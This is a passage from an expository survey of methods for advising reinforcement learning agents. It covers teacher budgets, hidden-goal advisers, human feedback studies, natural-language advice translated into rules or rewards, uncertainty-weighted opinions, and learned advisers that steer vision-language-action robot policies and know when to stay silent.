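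These gains depend on a well-chosen threshold. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of teacher and student and reported the best. Human advisers also have no Q-values to put into the formula, though most players can tell a tense moment in a game from a calm one.

The student's starting value estimates, which the adviser cannot see, can also delay the effect of good advice. Suppose all the can-collecting robot's estimates start at 20, far above the true values. It follows the advice to recharge, and the estimate for recharging falls to 20 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 20 − 20) = 19. The estimates for the untried actions are still 20, so the robot tries one of those next time. To the adviser, the robot seems to have ignored the advice. Torrey and Taylor saw this delay in students with optimistic starting estimates and used pessimistic ones throughout.

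A teacher doesn't have to be better than its student. Teachers with the 16-feature view sped up the learning of 7-feature students, provided that they gave advice on actual or predicted mistakes, and the students later outperformed their teachers. Consistency may also matter. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that the variability of a teacher's results, relative to their average, helps in choosing which policy should give the advice.

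### Letting the agent ask for attention

In Torrey and Taylor's method, only the advice given counts against the teacher's budget, but the teacher watches every step until the budget runs out. For a person, watching may take more effort than advising. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) therefore counted the states in which the teacher had to pay attention. They again used a program as the teacher and Pac-Man as the game.

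In their joint scheme, the student computes *I*(*s*) from its own Q-values and asks for the teacher's attention when the result is high. The teacher then computes *I*(*s*) from its own Q-values and corrects the student if the state really is important and the intended action is wrong. After giving advice, the teacher keeps watching until the student needs no more.

Students learned about as well under this scheme as under a teacher that watched constantly. The teacher examined 11% fewer states (64,711 instead of 72,382), but the teaching was spread over 140 games instead of 90. This longer schedule would suit a driver who is in the car anyway, but not an expert who has come to a laboratory for the day. When the student had first practised alone for 300 games instead of 100, the teacher examined about 92,000 fewer states than one that watched constantly.

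A beginner's Q-values are unreliable, so the student often asked for attention in states that didn't matter. These requests did little harm because the teacher could decline them. Missing an important state was worse. Students that asked when their Q-values were close together, a common sign of uncertainty, did worse than students that asked at random. In Pac-Man, close values often mean only that every move is fine. Amir and colleagues expect uncertainty to be a better guide in tasks where the agent can undo its mistakes, such as mapping new territory.

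They also found that students learned significantly faster when the teacher knew each student's intended action, because the teacher could save its advice for real mistakes. The teacher also had to watch for longer, presumably because its advice budget lasted longer.

### When the adviser doesn't know the goal

All these teachers knew the student's goal. *Giving Advice to Agents with Hidden Goals* (Rosman and Ramamoorthy, 2014) uses the example of a visitor wandering through a hospital looking for a ward. The building acts as the advisor and can detect the visitor's path but not the destination, and it has to decide whether to help and what to suggest.

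Their adviser, a program, learns "common sense" from people or agents who know their way. In each place, it counts how many of the known routes take each direction. Suppose two routes through a junction turn left and one goes straight on, and every direction starts with a count of 1 so that none is ruled out. The counts are then 3 for left, 2 for straight on and 1 for each of the other two directions, and the adviser recommends left with a probability of about 3/7. It also needs a rule for when to speak:

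$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\theta_s(A),\; P(A \mid s,H)\big] \ge \kappa$$

Here θ<sub>s</sub>(*A*) is the common-sense distribution over actions in state *s*, and *P*(*A*|*s*,*H*) is the adviser's forecast of the visitor's next action, given the path *H* so far. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, and κ is the penalty for giving advice. The forecast mixes the case where the visitor behaves normally with the case where the visitor moves at random.

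Suppose the common-sense probabilities in a corridor are 85% for going forward and 5% for each other direction, and the adviser initially considers both kinds of visitor equally likely. The divergence is 0.21, below the threshold of κ = 0.5 used in the main experiments, so the adviser stays silent. If the visitor steps forward, the divergence falls to 0.05. If the visitor turns back instead, the probability that they are lost rises to five in six, the divergence reaches 0.53, and the adviser speaks.

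Rosman and Ramamoorthy tested the method on simulated agents in a 30 × 30 maze with eight possible goals, each worth 1,000 points. An agent that moved at random averaged 50 points without advice and 900 with it, equivalent to reaching the goal in 18 of 20 tasks instead of one. An agent that always turned left improved from 150 to 750, and a Q-learning agent from 150 to 1,000.

The maze suited the method because the adviser had seen expert routes to all eight goals, so the common routes it recommended led to places where the goal might be, and because the agents that did not learn always followed its advice. The method would work less well for an electrician heading to a fuse box in a hospital. The adviser has only two explanations for an unusual path, so it would probably treat the electrician as lost and recommend the way to the wards. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) proposed a more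 general model, in which the assistant treats the goal as a hidden part of the state and reasons about it explicitly. Finding the best help in such models is computationally very hard.

Another approach is to infer an agent's preferences by changing the rewards it can earn. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) considers an outsider who can offer an agent limited rewards but cannot choose its actions, like parents who want a child to come straight home from school. This is reward manipulation rather than advice. The incentives are meant to change the agent's best policy, unlike the potential-based bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell, which preserve it.

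Watching alone is not enough, because many different preferences produce the same behaviour. A child who always goes to the park may like it slightly better than home or very much better, and the size of the treat needed depends on which. The outsider therefore experiments:

1. Work out which reward functions could explain the agent's present behaviour.
2. Pick one as a guess, and calculate incentives that would produce the desired behaviour if the guess were right.
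3. Offer the incentives and watch what the agent does.
4. If the agent behaves as desired, stop. Otherwise discard every reward function that conflicts with its response, and guess again.

If the child's preference for the park is worth between 0 and 8 and an offer of 4 fails, the preference is worth at least 4. The next offer is 6, and each failure halves the range. Real problems have an unknown number for every state, but the same principle applies. In a companion paper, *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), Zhang and Parkes showed that for one chosen target policy, the number of rounds can, with high probability, grow only logarithmically with the size of the search space. Finding the best policy that a limited budget can induce is much harder (NP-hard, even when the outsider knows the agent's rewards). Their experiments on that version needed few rounds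 in problems with up to 20 states and 5 actions.

The method assumes that the agent already acts optimally for its own rewards and doesn't hold out for a better offer. A learning agent violates the assumption of optimality. The robot that searches on a low battery does so because its estimates are wrong, but an outsider using this method would conclude that its rewards favour draining the battery. Someone who sees only behaviour cannot easily tell a mistaken agent from one with a different goal.

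### What people try to communicate

The advisers discussed so far have all been programs. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) recorded some of the habits of human advisers in a game called Sophie's Kitchen. Eighteen participants taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie learned by Q-learning, and participants could only use the mouse to send positive or negative scores. They could click on an object to show that a score was about it, but the learning algorithm ignored which object they had clicked.

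Many participants used grades as guidance, even though the instructions described the messages as feedback. For eight participants, fewer than half of their object messages were about the object Sophie had just used. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 participants praised an empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing useful with it yet, so the praise could only mean "use this next".

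Participants also adapted to what they saw. They gave more feedback as training went on, and some said they had only gradually realised that their feedback was working. This timing suits a Q-learning agent poorly, because early rewards help it more. Many tried the object messages, saw no effect and stopped. Positive messages made up 69.8% of the total on average, and most participants sent mostly positive messages even in the first quarter, when Sophie was doing most things wrong. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) confirmed in later experiments that whether people praise or criticise a decision depends on how the learner currently behaves.

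Thomaz and colleagues responded with a redesign that let the person and the agent, Sophie, communicate more. The person would give guidance with a separate mouse button, so that clicking on the bowl would make Sophie choose an action involving it. After criticism, Sophie would undo her last action where possible to acknowledge it. Before choosing between actions with equal value estimates, she would look back and forth between the objects involved. The person could then see that she was undecided, which is what matters most to an adviser about her value estimates, without seeing the estimates themselves.

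### Giving people time

An adviser who knows what to say may still be too slow to say it. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015) varied an agent's speed while 30 online workers trained a virtual dog with rewards and punishments, which are evaluative feedback rather than advice. When the dog took small, quick steps, 77.8% of training tasks succeeded, compared with 91.1% to 93.3% under the other three combinations of step size and pace, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). One likely cause was that a second punishment could arrive while the dog was still replanning after the first. Slowing the dog down has a drawback, however, since workers did 37% less training when it moved slowly.

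An interface can also let the person rewind the game instead of slowing it down. In *Let's Do the Time Warp Again* (Burn, Crabbe and Hwa, 2021), 49 college students watched an agent learn Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. A student who saw a mistake could freeze the game, rewind up to 50 states and take over from there. Each student had ten minutes and a limit of 5,000 actions, and the agents then trained alone.

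| Who helped the agent | Average final reward |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 26.38 |
| 49 college students | 40.96 |
| Program, joint scheme of Amir and colleagues | 41.78 |
| Program, mistake correcting | 42.46 |
| Program, importance advising | 44.80 |

Ten minutes of help from a student, who usually knew nothing about reinforcement learning, was nearly as useful as help from a fully trained program. The students could not see the agent's value estimates or what information made up its state. It is unclear how much the rewinding contributed, because no group worked without it. The interface was also direct, in that the student moved the frog, and the result resembled a short demonstration that started when the student chose. Whenever the student pressed nothing, the system recorded "do nothing" as the chosen action, counted it against the budget and updated the agent's estimates with it.

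Burn and colleagues also divided the students by how well their agents played at the end of the human session. The agents that played worse at that point finished better (42.22 against 39.27, p = 0.006), possibly because their teachers had led them through more of the game. If so, an adviser who judges by the agent's immediate performance may be optimising the wrong thing, and a display that shows only the current score would make this more likely.

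### Showing the adviser what the agent will do, and what it did with the advice

Mistake correcting requires the agent to announce its next action. When the adviser is a person, a screen can show that action, as the line of dots does in Cai, Peng and Zhou's driving display.

An agent can perform well without using a person's advice, so good performance can mislead the adviser into thinking the agent used it. *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop* (Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati, 2022) demonstrated this with a simulated humanoid that earned rewards for walking. A person compared pairs of pictures of the humanoid and preferred those in which it stood upright, which was bad advice for walking. The learning algorithm gave the person's preferences an adjustable weight, and the humanoid reached a nearly optimal score anyway. A person who saw only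 the score might conclude that standing upright had been the key to success.

Verma and colleagues had the agent report its preferences in the same form as the person's advice. They arranged the person's choices as a knockout tournament, with the preferred picture advancing each time, and condensed the result into a tree. They then reran the tournament, using the agent's combined reward, including its weighting of the advice, to pick the winners. The agent's tree had bent postures near the top, where the person's had upright ones.

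All 20 participants who saw the two trees recognised that they expressed different preferences, and 85% agreed that the agent's tree favoured bent postures. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the question was leading. Participants learned that the first tree favoured a straight posture and then had to say whether the second favoured a bent one. Nobody gave the humanoid new advice after seeing the trees, so it remains unknown whether a person who learns that an agent rejected their advice would correct it, repeat it more firmly or give up, as many of Sophie's teachers did with their object messages.

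## Turning sentences into advice an agent can use

A football coach tells a player, "If an opponent is close, pass." A learning agent can use that sentence only after it is translated into a condition to check, an action to favour and a change in how the agent chooses actions.

The condition is the hardest part. The agent measures distances, so somebody has to choose a figure for "close", such as 8 metres. The action is also incomplete because the coach didn't name a teammate. The last step is to decide how much weight to give the coach's opinion.

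Suppose the player has the ball, an opponent is 5 metres away, and the system adds 2 points to any action the coach recommends. The agent's estimates here are invented:

| Action | Agent's estimate | Added by the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the ball | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Pass to the nearer teammate | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Pass to the farther teammate | 6.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |

The advice changes the agent's choice from holding the ball to passing to the nearer teammate. It favours both passes equally, so the agent chooses between them using its own estimates. If the opponent were 12 metres away, the advice's condition would be false and the agent would hold the ball.

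### Rules written by hand

In early systems, the adviser did most of the translating. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996), an observer watched a learning agent and could write suggestions in a simple programming language at any point during training. The system inserted this advice into the neural network that the agent used to estimate its Q-values.

According to lecture slides from Kansas State University (2000), a compiler first replaces terms such as "close" with tests that the agent can run on its own inputs. The system then installs each rule in the network. In such networks, a rule typically becomes an extra unit that switches on when the condition holds and raises the value of the recommended action. The unit's connections are ordinary weights, so later learning can change them. For example, if passing at 8 metres turns out to be too early,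 the agent can shift its cut-off for "close".

Maclin and Shavlik found that good advice produced statistically significant gains in reward no matter when in training the observer gave it, and that additional advice increased reward further. But the observer first had to learn the programming language used to write the advice.

### From English to a formal rule

Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, wanted people to be able to use ordinary English. Their target was CLANG, a formal language in which coaching programs instruct teams of simulated footballers. Their simplest parser replaces phrases with pieces of CLANG, from the smallest phrase upwards. It handles "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10" as follows:

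1. "Player 2 has the ball" matches a pattern for conditions and becomes a test of who has the ball.
2. "Pass to player 10" matches a pattern for actions.
3. "Player 2 should", followed by an action, becomes an instruction to player 2.
4. "If", followed by a condition and an instruction, becomes a complete rule.

Writing such patterns by hand takes a lot of work, so a program learned them from examples. Kuhlmann and colleagues took 500 CLANG statements from a 2003 coaching competition and wrote an English version of each. The learned parser got about a third of new sentences completely right and most of the others mostly right, though a mostly right translation may still send the ball to the wrong player. The test was easier than real coaching because every English sentence was written from a formal rule, which guaranteed that a correct translation existed. A sentence like "If an opponent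 is close, pass" has no correct translation until someone specifies what distance counts as close.

For the learning experiment, Kuhlmann and colleagues watched simulated players, noted some weaknesses and wrote four rules directly in formal terms, so the parser played no part. The task was keepaway, in which three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers on a 20 × 20 metre field. The keepers receive a constant reward for every time step, so a Q-value estimates how long they will keep the ball. Whenever a rule applied, the system added 2.0 to the value of an action the rule recommended, or subtracted 2.0 from one it advised against. The researchers ran five trials with each rule and five without advice.

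| Rule | Effect on how long the keepers kept the ball |
|---|---|
| Hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres | Consistently longer |
| Pass to a teammate in another quarter of the field if no opponent is there | Longer |
| Pass to a teammate if no opponent is in the lane between you | Somewhat longer |
| Don't pass along the edge of the field | No consistent change |

The bonus of 2.0 is permanent, but the agent can learn to offset it. If a pass is really worth 8.0, the learned part of the estimate can settle at 6.0, making the total correct. One would therefore expect advice to speed up early learning and make little difference later. Instead, the keepers with the first two rules learned no faster but ended up playing better, which surprised Kuhlmann and colleagues. This may be because the rules had access to the full state of the game, while the learner had only 13 distances and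 angles, which did not show which quarter of the field a player was in. That explanation fits the hold rule less well, because the distance to the nearest opponent was one of the 13.

Combining rules usually gave worse results than using one alone, though still better than no advice. If one rule adds 2.0 to holding and another adds 2.0 to passing, the gap between the two actions doesn't change, so the advice has no effect on the choice.

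### Advice without numbers

A parser for conditions is of little use if people don't state them. In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) asked five people to explain how to play a version of Super Mario Bros. None gave a number for distance, position or speed. They talked about objects, with advice such as to jump on enemies and collect coins.

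*Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) had already proposed a way to use such sentences. The system attaches the action to a type of object, and the agent works out the missing condition. The agent keeps a separate table of Q-values for each type of object, with the object's position relative to Mario as part of the state. When an enemy appears in a new position, the agent follows the advice a fixed number of times there, for instance 25, and updates its estimates as usual. After that it ignores the advice and relies on the estimates. One agent was advised to jump quickly to the right when it met a Goomba, a walking enemy. It learned that this works when the Goomba is at a medium distance to the right but hurts Mario when the Goomba is directly overhead.

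The system gives an advised action a temporary value of 2,000, far more than any reward in the game, so that the agent follows the advice at first. An action the person warned against gets −2,000. When several objects are on the screen, the agent adds up the values for each action. In an example from Krening and colleagues with a coin and an enemy, the advice is to move right for coins and jump right for enemies, and the warnings are not to move left for coins or walk right for enemies.

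| Action | At first: coin + enemy | After learning: coin + enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Jump right | 0 + 2,000 = 2,000 | 10 + 50 = 60 |
| Move right | 2,000 − 2,000 = 0 | 10 − 50 = −40 |
| Move left | −2,000 + 0 = −2,000 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

Without the warnings, the agent might have followed the coin advice into the enemy. At first it treats both warnings as equally serious. It then learns from experience that missing a coin does very little harm and walking into an enemy does a lot, so it comes to prefer moving left to moving right.

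### Sorting "do" from "do not"

The system also has to identify which sentences are warnings. Krening and colleagues tried a sentiment analyser trained on film reviews, which labels text as positive, neutral or negative. They treated positive and neutral sentences as advice and negative ones as warnings.

Using sentiment to separate advice from warnings often failed at first, because advice about games can mention unpleasant things. The analyser labelled "There are holes in the ground you should jump over" as negative, although it advises jumping. Only 47% of the free explanations it labelled negative were warnings. Krening and colleagues therefore split each negative sentence into clauses and treated it as advice if at least half of the clauses were positive or neutral. In the example, the clause about the holes is negative and the one about jumping is neutral, so the sentence counts as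 advice. Splitting sentences this way raised accuracy on free explanations from 56% to 83%.

On a second set, in which the researcher prompted people to name one action for each object, accuracy rose from 50% to 86%. But a program that labelled every sentence as advice would have been right 91% of the time, because only 4 of the 44 were warnings.

With the prompt, people produced more usable sentences (27 instead of 19), but nearly all of them said "jump", and a Mario who only jumps on the spot loses. Krening and colleagues attribute this to the effort of remembering the objects while fitting an answer to the required form. A written survey with pictures and lists of actions brought the variety back. Chasms killed Mario more often than anything else, and everyone in the survey mentioned what to do about them, whereas nobody had when explaining the game freely.

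The agents learned from the survey answers, in which people had already matched objects to actions, not from the recorded speech. After 400 trials, the agent with the best participant's advice fell into 16% of the chasms it met. An agent with no advice fell into 34%, as did an agent with deliberately bad advice written by one of the researchers. Warnings roughly doubled the reward agents earned for some objects.

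Mediocre advice could be harder to recover from than terrible advice. When the advised action is terrible, its estimated value soon becomes negative, and the untried actions, which start at 0, look better. When the advised action earns a small positive reward, its estimate stays above 0, so the agent can find a better action only by exploring at random.

### Applying old explanations to new situations

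Object-focused advice still applies when a familiar object appears in a new position. An explanation such as "I moved left because a car was coming" should apply even in new scenes, provided the system can tell which scenes it fits.

Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2018), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, used an encoder-decoder network, a design from machine translation, and the game Frogger. The network learned to reconstruct a state and an action from a description of the action and the reason for it. In a new state, the system looks through the stored explanations for the one that best describes what the agent now faces. The network then gives each action a probability under that explanation, and the agent combines these probabilities with its own:

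$$\Pr(a) = \frac{\Pr_q(a)\,\Pr_{lc}(a)}{\sum_{a'} \Pr_q(a')\,\Pr_{lc}(a')}$$

Here Pr<sub>q</sub> comes from the agent's Q-values and Pr<sub>lc</sub> from the explanation. Suppose the agent would go up with probability 0.5, left with 0.3 and wait with 0.2, while the explanation gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The products are 0.10, 0.21 and 0.02. Dividing by their sum gives 0.30, 0.64 and 0.06, so the agent now favours going left.

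Agents with explanations learned much faster than a Q-learning agent on three maps of increasing difficulty. On the middle map, they were the only ones that had converged after 25,000 episodes. They also beat an agent trained on the same sort of recorded behaviour without any words, which is good evidence that the words helped. However, a program generated the explanations from a grammar, so they were far more regular than human speech.

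Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, replaced the generated sentences with 1,935 explanations that workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had given for actions in Frogger. An image-captioning network takes the screen image as input and writes new advice, such as "moved left get better position next move forward get around tunnel", rather than retrieving a stored sentence. A second network turns the advice and the image into scores for the actions, and the agent combines these with its own scores. The weight on the advice falls in steps, and after about 6,000 of the 10,500 episodes the agent relies on experience alone.

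The advice helped most when rewards were rare. In one test, the agent earned 400 points for reaching the goal, lost 20 for being hit by a car, and received no other rewards. An agent without advice learned to stay put because doing so lost no points. The advised agent reached the goal and kept reaching it after the advice had faded out.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to language. The Mechanical Turk data paired each explanation with a state and an action, so the advice networks may have learned only which moves people make. Tasrin and colleagues compared their agent only with one that had neither the words nor the human moves. Harrison and colleagues had included the comparison that would separate the effect of the words from that of the moves.

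### Learning to follow advice, then to act without it

All these systems need a way to translate sentences into something the agent can use. In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022) had the agent learn to do this itself. It receives advice as part of its observation, alongside the state and the task, and has to learn what the advice means. One of their test environments was BabyAI, a grid of rooms with doors, keys and balls. Training in BabyAI has three stages, followed by a test.

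To teach the agent simple advice, the coach names the next action at every step, and the agent earns a reward for taking that action. It learns quickly because the reward is immediate and the training tasks are easy.

**Using simple advice to learn richer advice.** "Open the blue door" takes many steps to carry out, so learning its meaning from rewards is slow. Instead, the coach steers the agent to the door one action at a time, while the system also records the subgoal that applies at each moment. It then trains a policy to produce the same actions from the subgoal alone:

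$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log q_{\phi}(a_t \mid s_t, \tau, c^h_t)\right]$$

Here *c<sup>h</sup>* is the richer advice, τ is the task, and *q* is the probability the policy assigns to the action the agent took under the simpler advice. This is supervised learning, with no further trial and error.

**Learning a new task.** The agent faces a task it has not seen before, such as unlocking a door with a key of the right colour. The coach guides it with subgoals or other advice it already understands, and the system records the agent's actions. A final policy learns to choose the same actions from the state and the task alone, and it acts without a coach during testing.

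The coach can also give advice afterwards. The agent attempts the task alone, the coach adds advice at several points in the recording, and the advice-following policy fills in the right action for each step. This worked at least as well as live coaching in two kinds of maze, but not in BabyAI.

### What the coaching cost, and who did it

Watkins and colleagues counted supervision in "advice units", where one unit is a piece of advice, a reward or a demonstrated action. In mazes where the agent steers a simple point, the best form of advice needed about an eighth as many units as demonstrations and less than a twentieth as many as reinforcement learning with frequent rewards. These totals include the units used to teach the agent to understand advice. The savings made up for that teaching after four mazes, but for a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, this might take many more tasks.

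The comparison with reinforcement learning favors advice because it counts every reward as if a person had entered it by hand. In practice, someone usually writes a program that computes the rewards, which may take a long time at first but very little afterward. Watkins and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a click, a sentence and a carefully graded reward don't take equal effort.

Scripted programs did the coaching in most of the experiments and supplied all the language advice. A program wrote the subgoal sentences in BabyAI, so the agent never had to interpret a person's own wording. In a smaller test, researchers at Berkeley coached agents for 30 minutes by clicking on the screen to show where to go next. The agents had already learned to follow such waypoints from a scripted coach. In BabyAI, the results were slightly worse and more variable than those from 30 minutes of demonstrations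 with the arrow keys. With the ant, whose legs nobody could control by hand, 30 minutes of clicking did about as well as reinforcement learning with thousands more advice units. Each condition had only two or three runs, and several coaches found the interface awkward.

An agent can appear to understand "open the door" when it is only responding to the door in front of it, if the two always occurred together in training. The sentence would then not help it in a room with two doors. About half of the BabyAI policies for richer advice did poorly on new tasks until Watkins and colleagues gave them extra training with simpler advice. The form of the advice also mattered. An agent at (3, 4) learned far more easily from "two squares right" than from "go to (5, 4)", although it could have worked out one from the other.

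An agent's poor understanding of advice also limits its final performance. In some ant mazes, the advised agents levelled off, while reinforcement learning became nearly perfect when given a million advice units. A coach who sees the agent get stuck can switch to simpler advice for a while, which uses more units but relies less on the agent's interpretation.

### Advice that comes with a degree of certainty

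None of these systems can use the difference between "there's a hole there" and "I think there's a hole there". *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) represents this difference with subjective logic, a form of probability theory that separates doubt from disbelief. An opinion has a belief *b*, a disbelief *d* and an uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1, and a base rate *a*, which is the probability to assume without any evidence. The opinion converts to an ordinary probability as *b* + *au*.

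One example is a frozen lake, a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent has to reach the bottom right corner without falling into a hole. The adviser writes each piece of advice in a small formal language, as a cell and a score from −2 to 2. The line "[1,1], −2" means that row 1, column 1 (counting from 0) is a bad place to be. The system calculates the adviser's certainty from their distance to the cell rather than asking for it, on the assumption that people know their surroundings best.

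Suppose the adviser stands in the bottom left corner. The cell is three steps away and the farthest corner is six, so *u* = 3/6 = 0.5. A score of −2 puts all the remaining weight on disbelief, which gives *b* = 0, *d* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.5. The agent has not begun to learn and chooses each of its four moves with a probability of 0.25. As an opinion, its view of a move into the cell is *b* = 0.25, *d* = 0.75 and *u* = 0. The system combines the two:

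$$b = \frac{b_1u_2 + b_2u_1 + b_1b_2}{1 - (b_1d_2 + b_2d_1)} = \frac{0.25 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.25 \times 0.5} = 0.143$$

The four probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the system rescales them. The move into the hole ends up at 0.16 and the other three at 0.28 each. For a hole five steps from the adviser, the uncertainty is 0.83 and the probability falls only to about 0.22. With complete certainty, the probability would fall to 0 and the agent would start out never making that move, so mistaken advice could keep it from taking a good route.

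Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, tested the method on a 12 × 12 lake. One adviser was a program and the other was one of the two researchers, and both knew the map. The researchers set the uncertainty by hand instead of calculating it. Each success earned one point, so a score is the number of successes in 10,000 attempts. The agent without advice averaged 698.

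| Uncertainty | Program, every cell | Program, holes and goal only | Person, 10% of cells | Person, 5% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

When uncertainty was low, an agent advised by a person who commented on one cell in ten did nearly as well as an agent advised by a program that commented on every cell. At an uncertainty of 0.6 or higher, none of the gains over the unadvised agent were statistically significant, and in one case the advised agent did worse.

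Because the advisers knew the map, raising the uncertainty mostly meant that the system gave less weight to correct advice, so the scores were bound to fall. Recording uncertainty is meant to limit the damage from wrong advice, and testing that would require advisers who make mistakes, preferably more often where they are unsure. The 2024 experiments came closer to this. Two people advised the agent from different corners of the lake, and the system calculated the uncertainty from distance. When each person commented on 10% of the cells, the agent succeeded 7,552 times with advisers at the start and the goal and 4,925 times with advisers in the other two corners, compared with 607 times without advice.

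### Language models as translators

Language models can now do much of what Kuhlmann and colleagues wanted their parser to do. An overview in *MIRA* (2026) describes some models that convert instructions into goals, constraints or formal representations for a reinforcement learner, and others that convert instructions into rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) returns to the formal advice language, but uses a language model to write the advice. The model turns an informal task description into a program in RLang, a language for giving task knowledge to learning agents. The program is a policy that can run on its own, though it may not be a good one. The agent uses a neural network to estimate Q-values, and it learns initial values from what happens when the program runs, without copying the program's actions. If the program sent the can-collecting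 robot out to search on a low battery, the robot could learn from the −3 reward that this is a bad idea instead of learning to do the same. The program also guides the agent's exploration.

To test how much bad advice the method could tolerate, the researchers replaced one or two of the program's sub-skills with random behaviour. The agent still learned much faster than one without help, which never learned the task. But random behaviour may be an easy kind of error to overcome, because it shows the agent a variety of actions. A model that misreads a sentence is more likely to write a rule that is wrong in the same way every time. Krening's Mario agents were slow to recover even from mediocre advice when it was consistent.

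A language model can also misread the situation to which the advice should apply. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025), a model looked at a map made of text characters and gave its own suggestions for what to do next, rather than translating a person's advice. The agent received these suggestions as part of its observation. When the researchers checked 30 suggestions by hand, 76% showed a correct reading of the map. In one task, agents with suggestions still reached 50% success after 120,000 frames, compared with 1.08 million for agents without them.

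Text maps and grids leave out the perception errors that robots would face. A rule such as "if the cup is on the table, pick it up" can be a perfect translation of what the person said and still fail because the vision system mistakes a bowl for the cup. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* proposes robot manipulation as a more realistic test of its method.

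## High-level commands carried out by a learned policy

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that uses a neural network to turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowls away", into movements. It has no parser or stored rules, and it does not translate the instruction into a formal rule that someone could inspect. The only evidence of how the network interpreted the instruction is therefore what the robot does next.

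An adviser who gives commands to a VLA can leave the movements to the policy, and so doesn't need to recognise bad ones as someone who blocks actions does. But the adviser has to know which wordings lead to good movements, and these aren't always the ones that describe the task best.

### A sentence as an action

Jeong and colleagues model the adviser's problem as a Markov decision process, the standard form of a reinforcement learning problem, with the adviser as the agent.

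| Part of the problem | What it is here |
|---|---|
| State | The camera images, the position of the arm and the original instruction |
| Action | A sentence |
| What happens next | The VLA turns the sentence into a short series of movements, the arm executes the first few, and the cameras take new images |
| Reward | 1 if the robot completes the task, otherwise 0 |

The VLA's weights are frozen, so it counts as part of the environment. Its responses are hard to predict because two sentences with the same meaning can produce very different behaviour, and there are far too many sentences to try them all. For some tasks no sentence works, because the words may have little effect on the VLA's behaviour or because it may never have learned the movement. For example, a robot trained only to pick things up and put them down may not be able to pour from a cup.

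### When commands help

A robot that receives no advice still has its original instruction, and it may do well with that alone. Jeong and colleagues therefore measure an adviser by its language improvement:

$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{adviser's sentences}) - \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{original instruction})$$

Suppose an adviser chooses the right command 90% of the time, the policy carries out a right command 70% of the time, and the robot fails in all other cases. The robot then succeeds 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the time. The commands raise the success rate by 13 percentage points if the robot would have succeeded 50% of the time on its own, but lower it by 17 points if it would have succeeded 80% of the time, even though 90% of the commands are right.

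The example also indicates which weakness matters more. An adviser who never chose wrongly would raise the figure only to 70%, while a policy that carried out every right command would raise it to 90%. (Real robots sometimes recover from a wrong command, which makes advice a little less risky than this.)

Steering is harmful when Δ is negative. To avoid this harm, the adviser has to know when to stay silent and leave the robot with its original instruction.

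### Learning what to say and when to say nothing

Jeong and colleagues trained their adviser, a vision-language model, in four steps:

1. **Narration.** Another model described videos of the VLA at work, 50 per task, and the adviser learned to produce similar descriptions from the camera images.
2. **Search.** A language model rewrote each series of sentences in 16 ways, varying the verbs and the names of objects. In simulation, the robot tried every version 25 times and the best eight another 75 times.
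3. **Imitation.** The adviser learned to produce the sentences that had improved success the most.
4. **Prediction of benefit.** A small extra network learned to predict Δ from the first camera image and the instruction.

If the predicted benefit is too low, the adviser gives no commands for the whole run. Jeong and colleagues calibrated this threshold instead of setting it at zero, because the predictions are less reliable in unfamiliar scenes, where the network may wrongly predict a benefit. Using scenes and wordings kept out of training, they set the threshold high enough to exclude about 90% of the cases in which steering had hurt performance.

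Suppose there are 19 such cases. The method ranks their predicted benefits from lowest to highest and uses the 18th as the threshold. If a new harmful case comes from the same kind of conditions, its prediction is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The adviser wrongly speaks only if that prediction takes one of the top two places, with probability 2/20, or 10%.

They tested the adviser in 10,000 simulated runs, in which a robot arm did household tasks such as putting two items in a basket.

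| Rule for speaking | Steered when it would hurt | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 70.93% |
| Predicted benefit of at least zero | 38.92% | 74.96% |
| Predicted benefit above the calibrated threshold | 9.31% | 75.96% |

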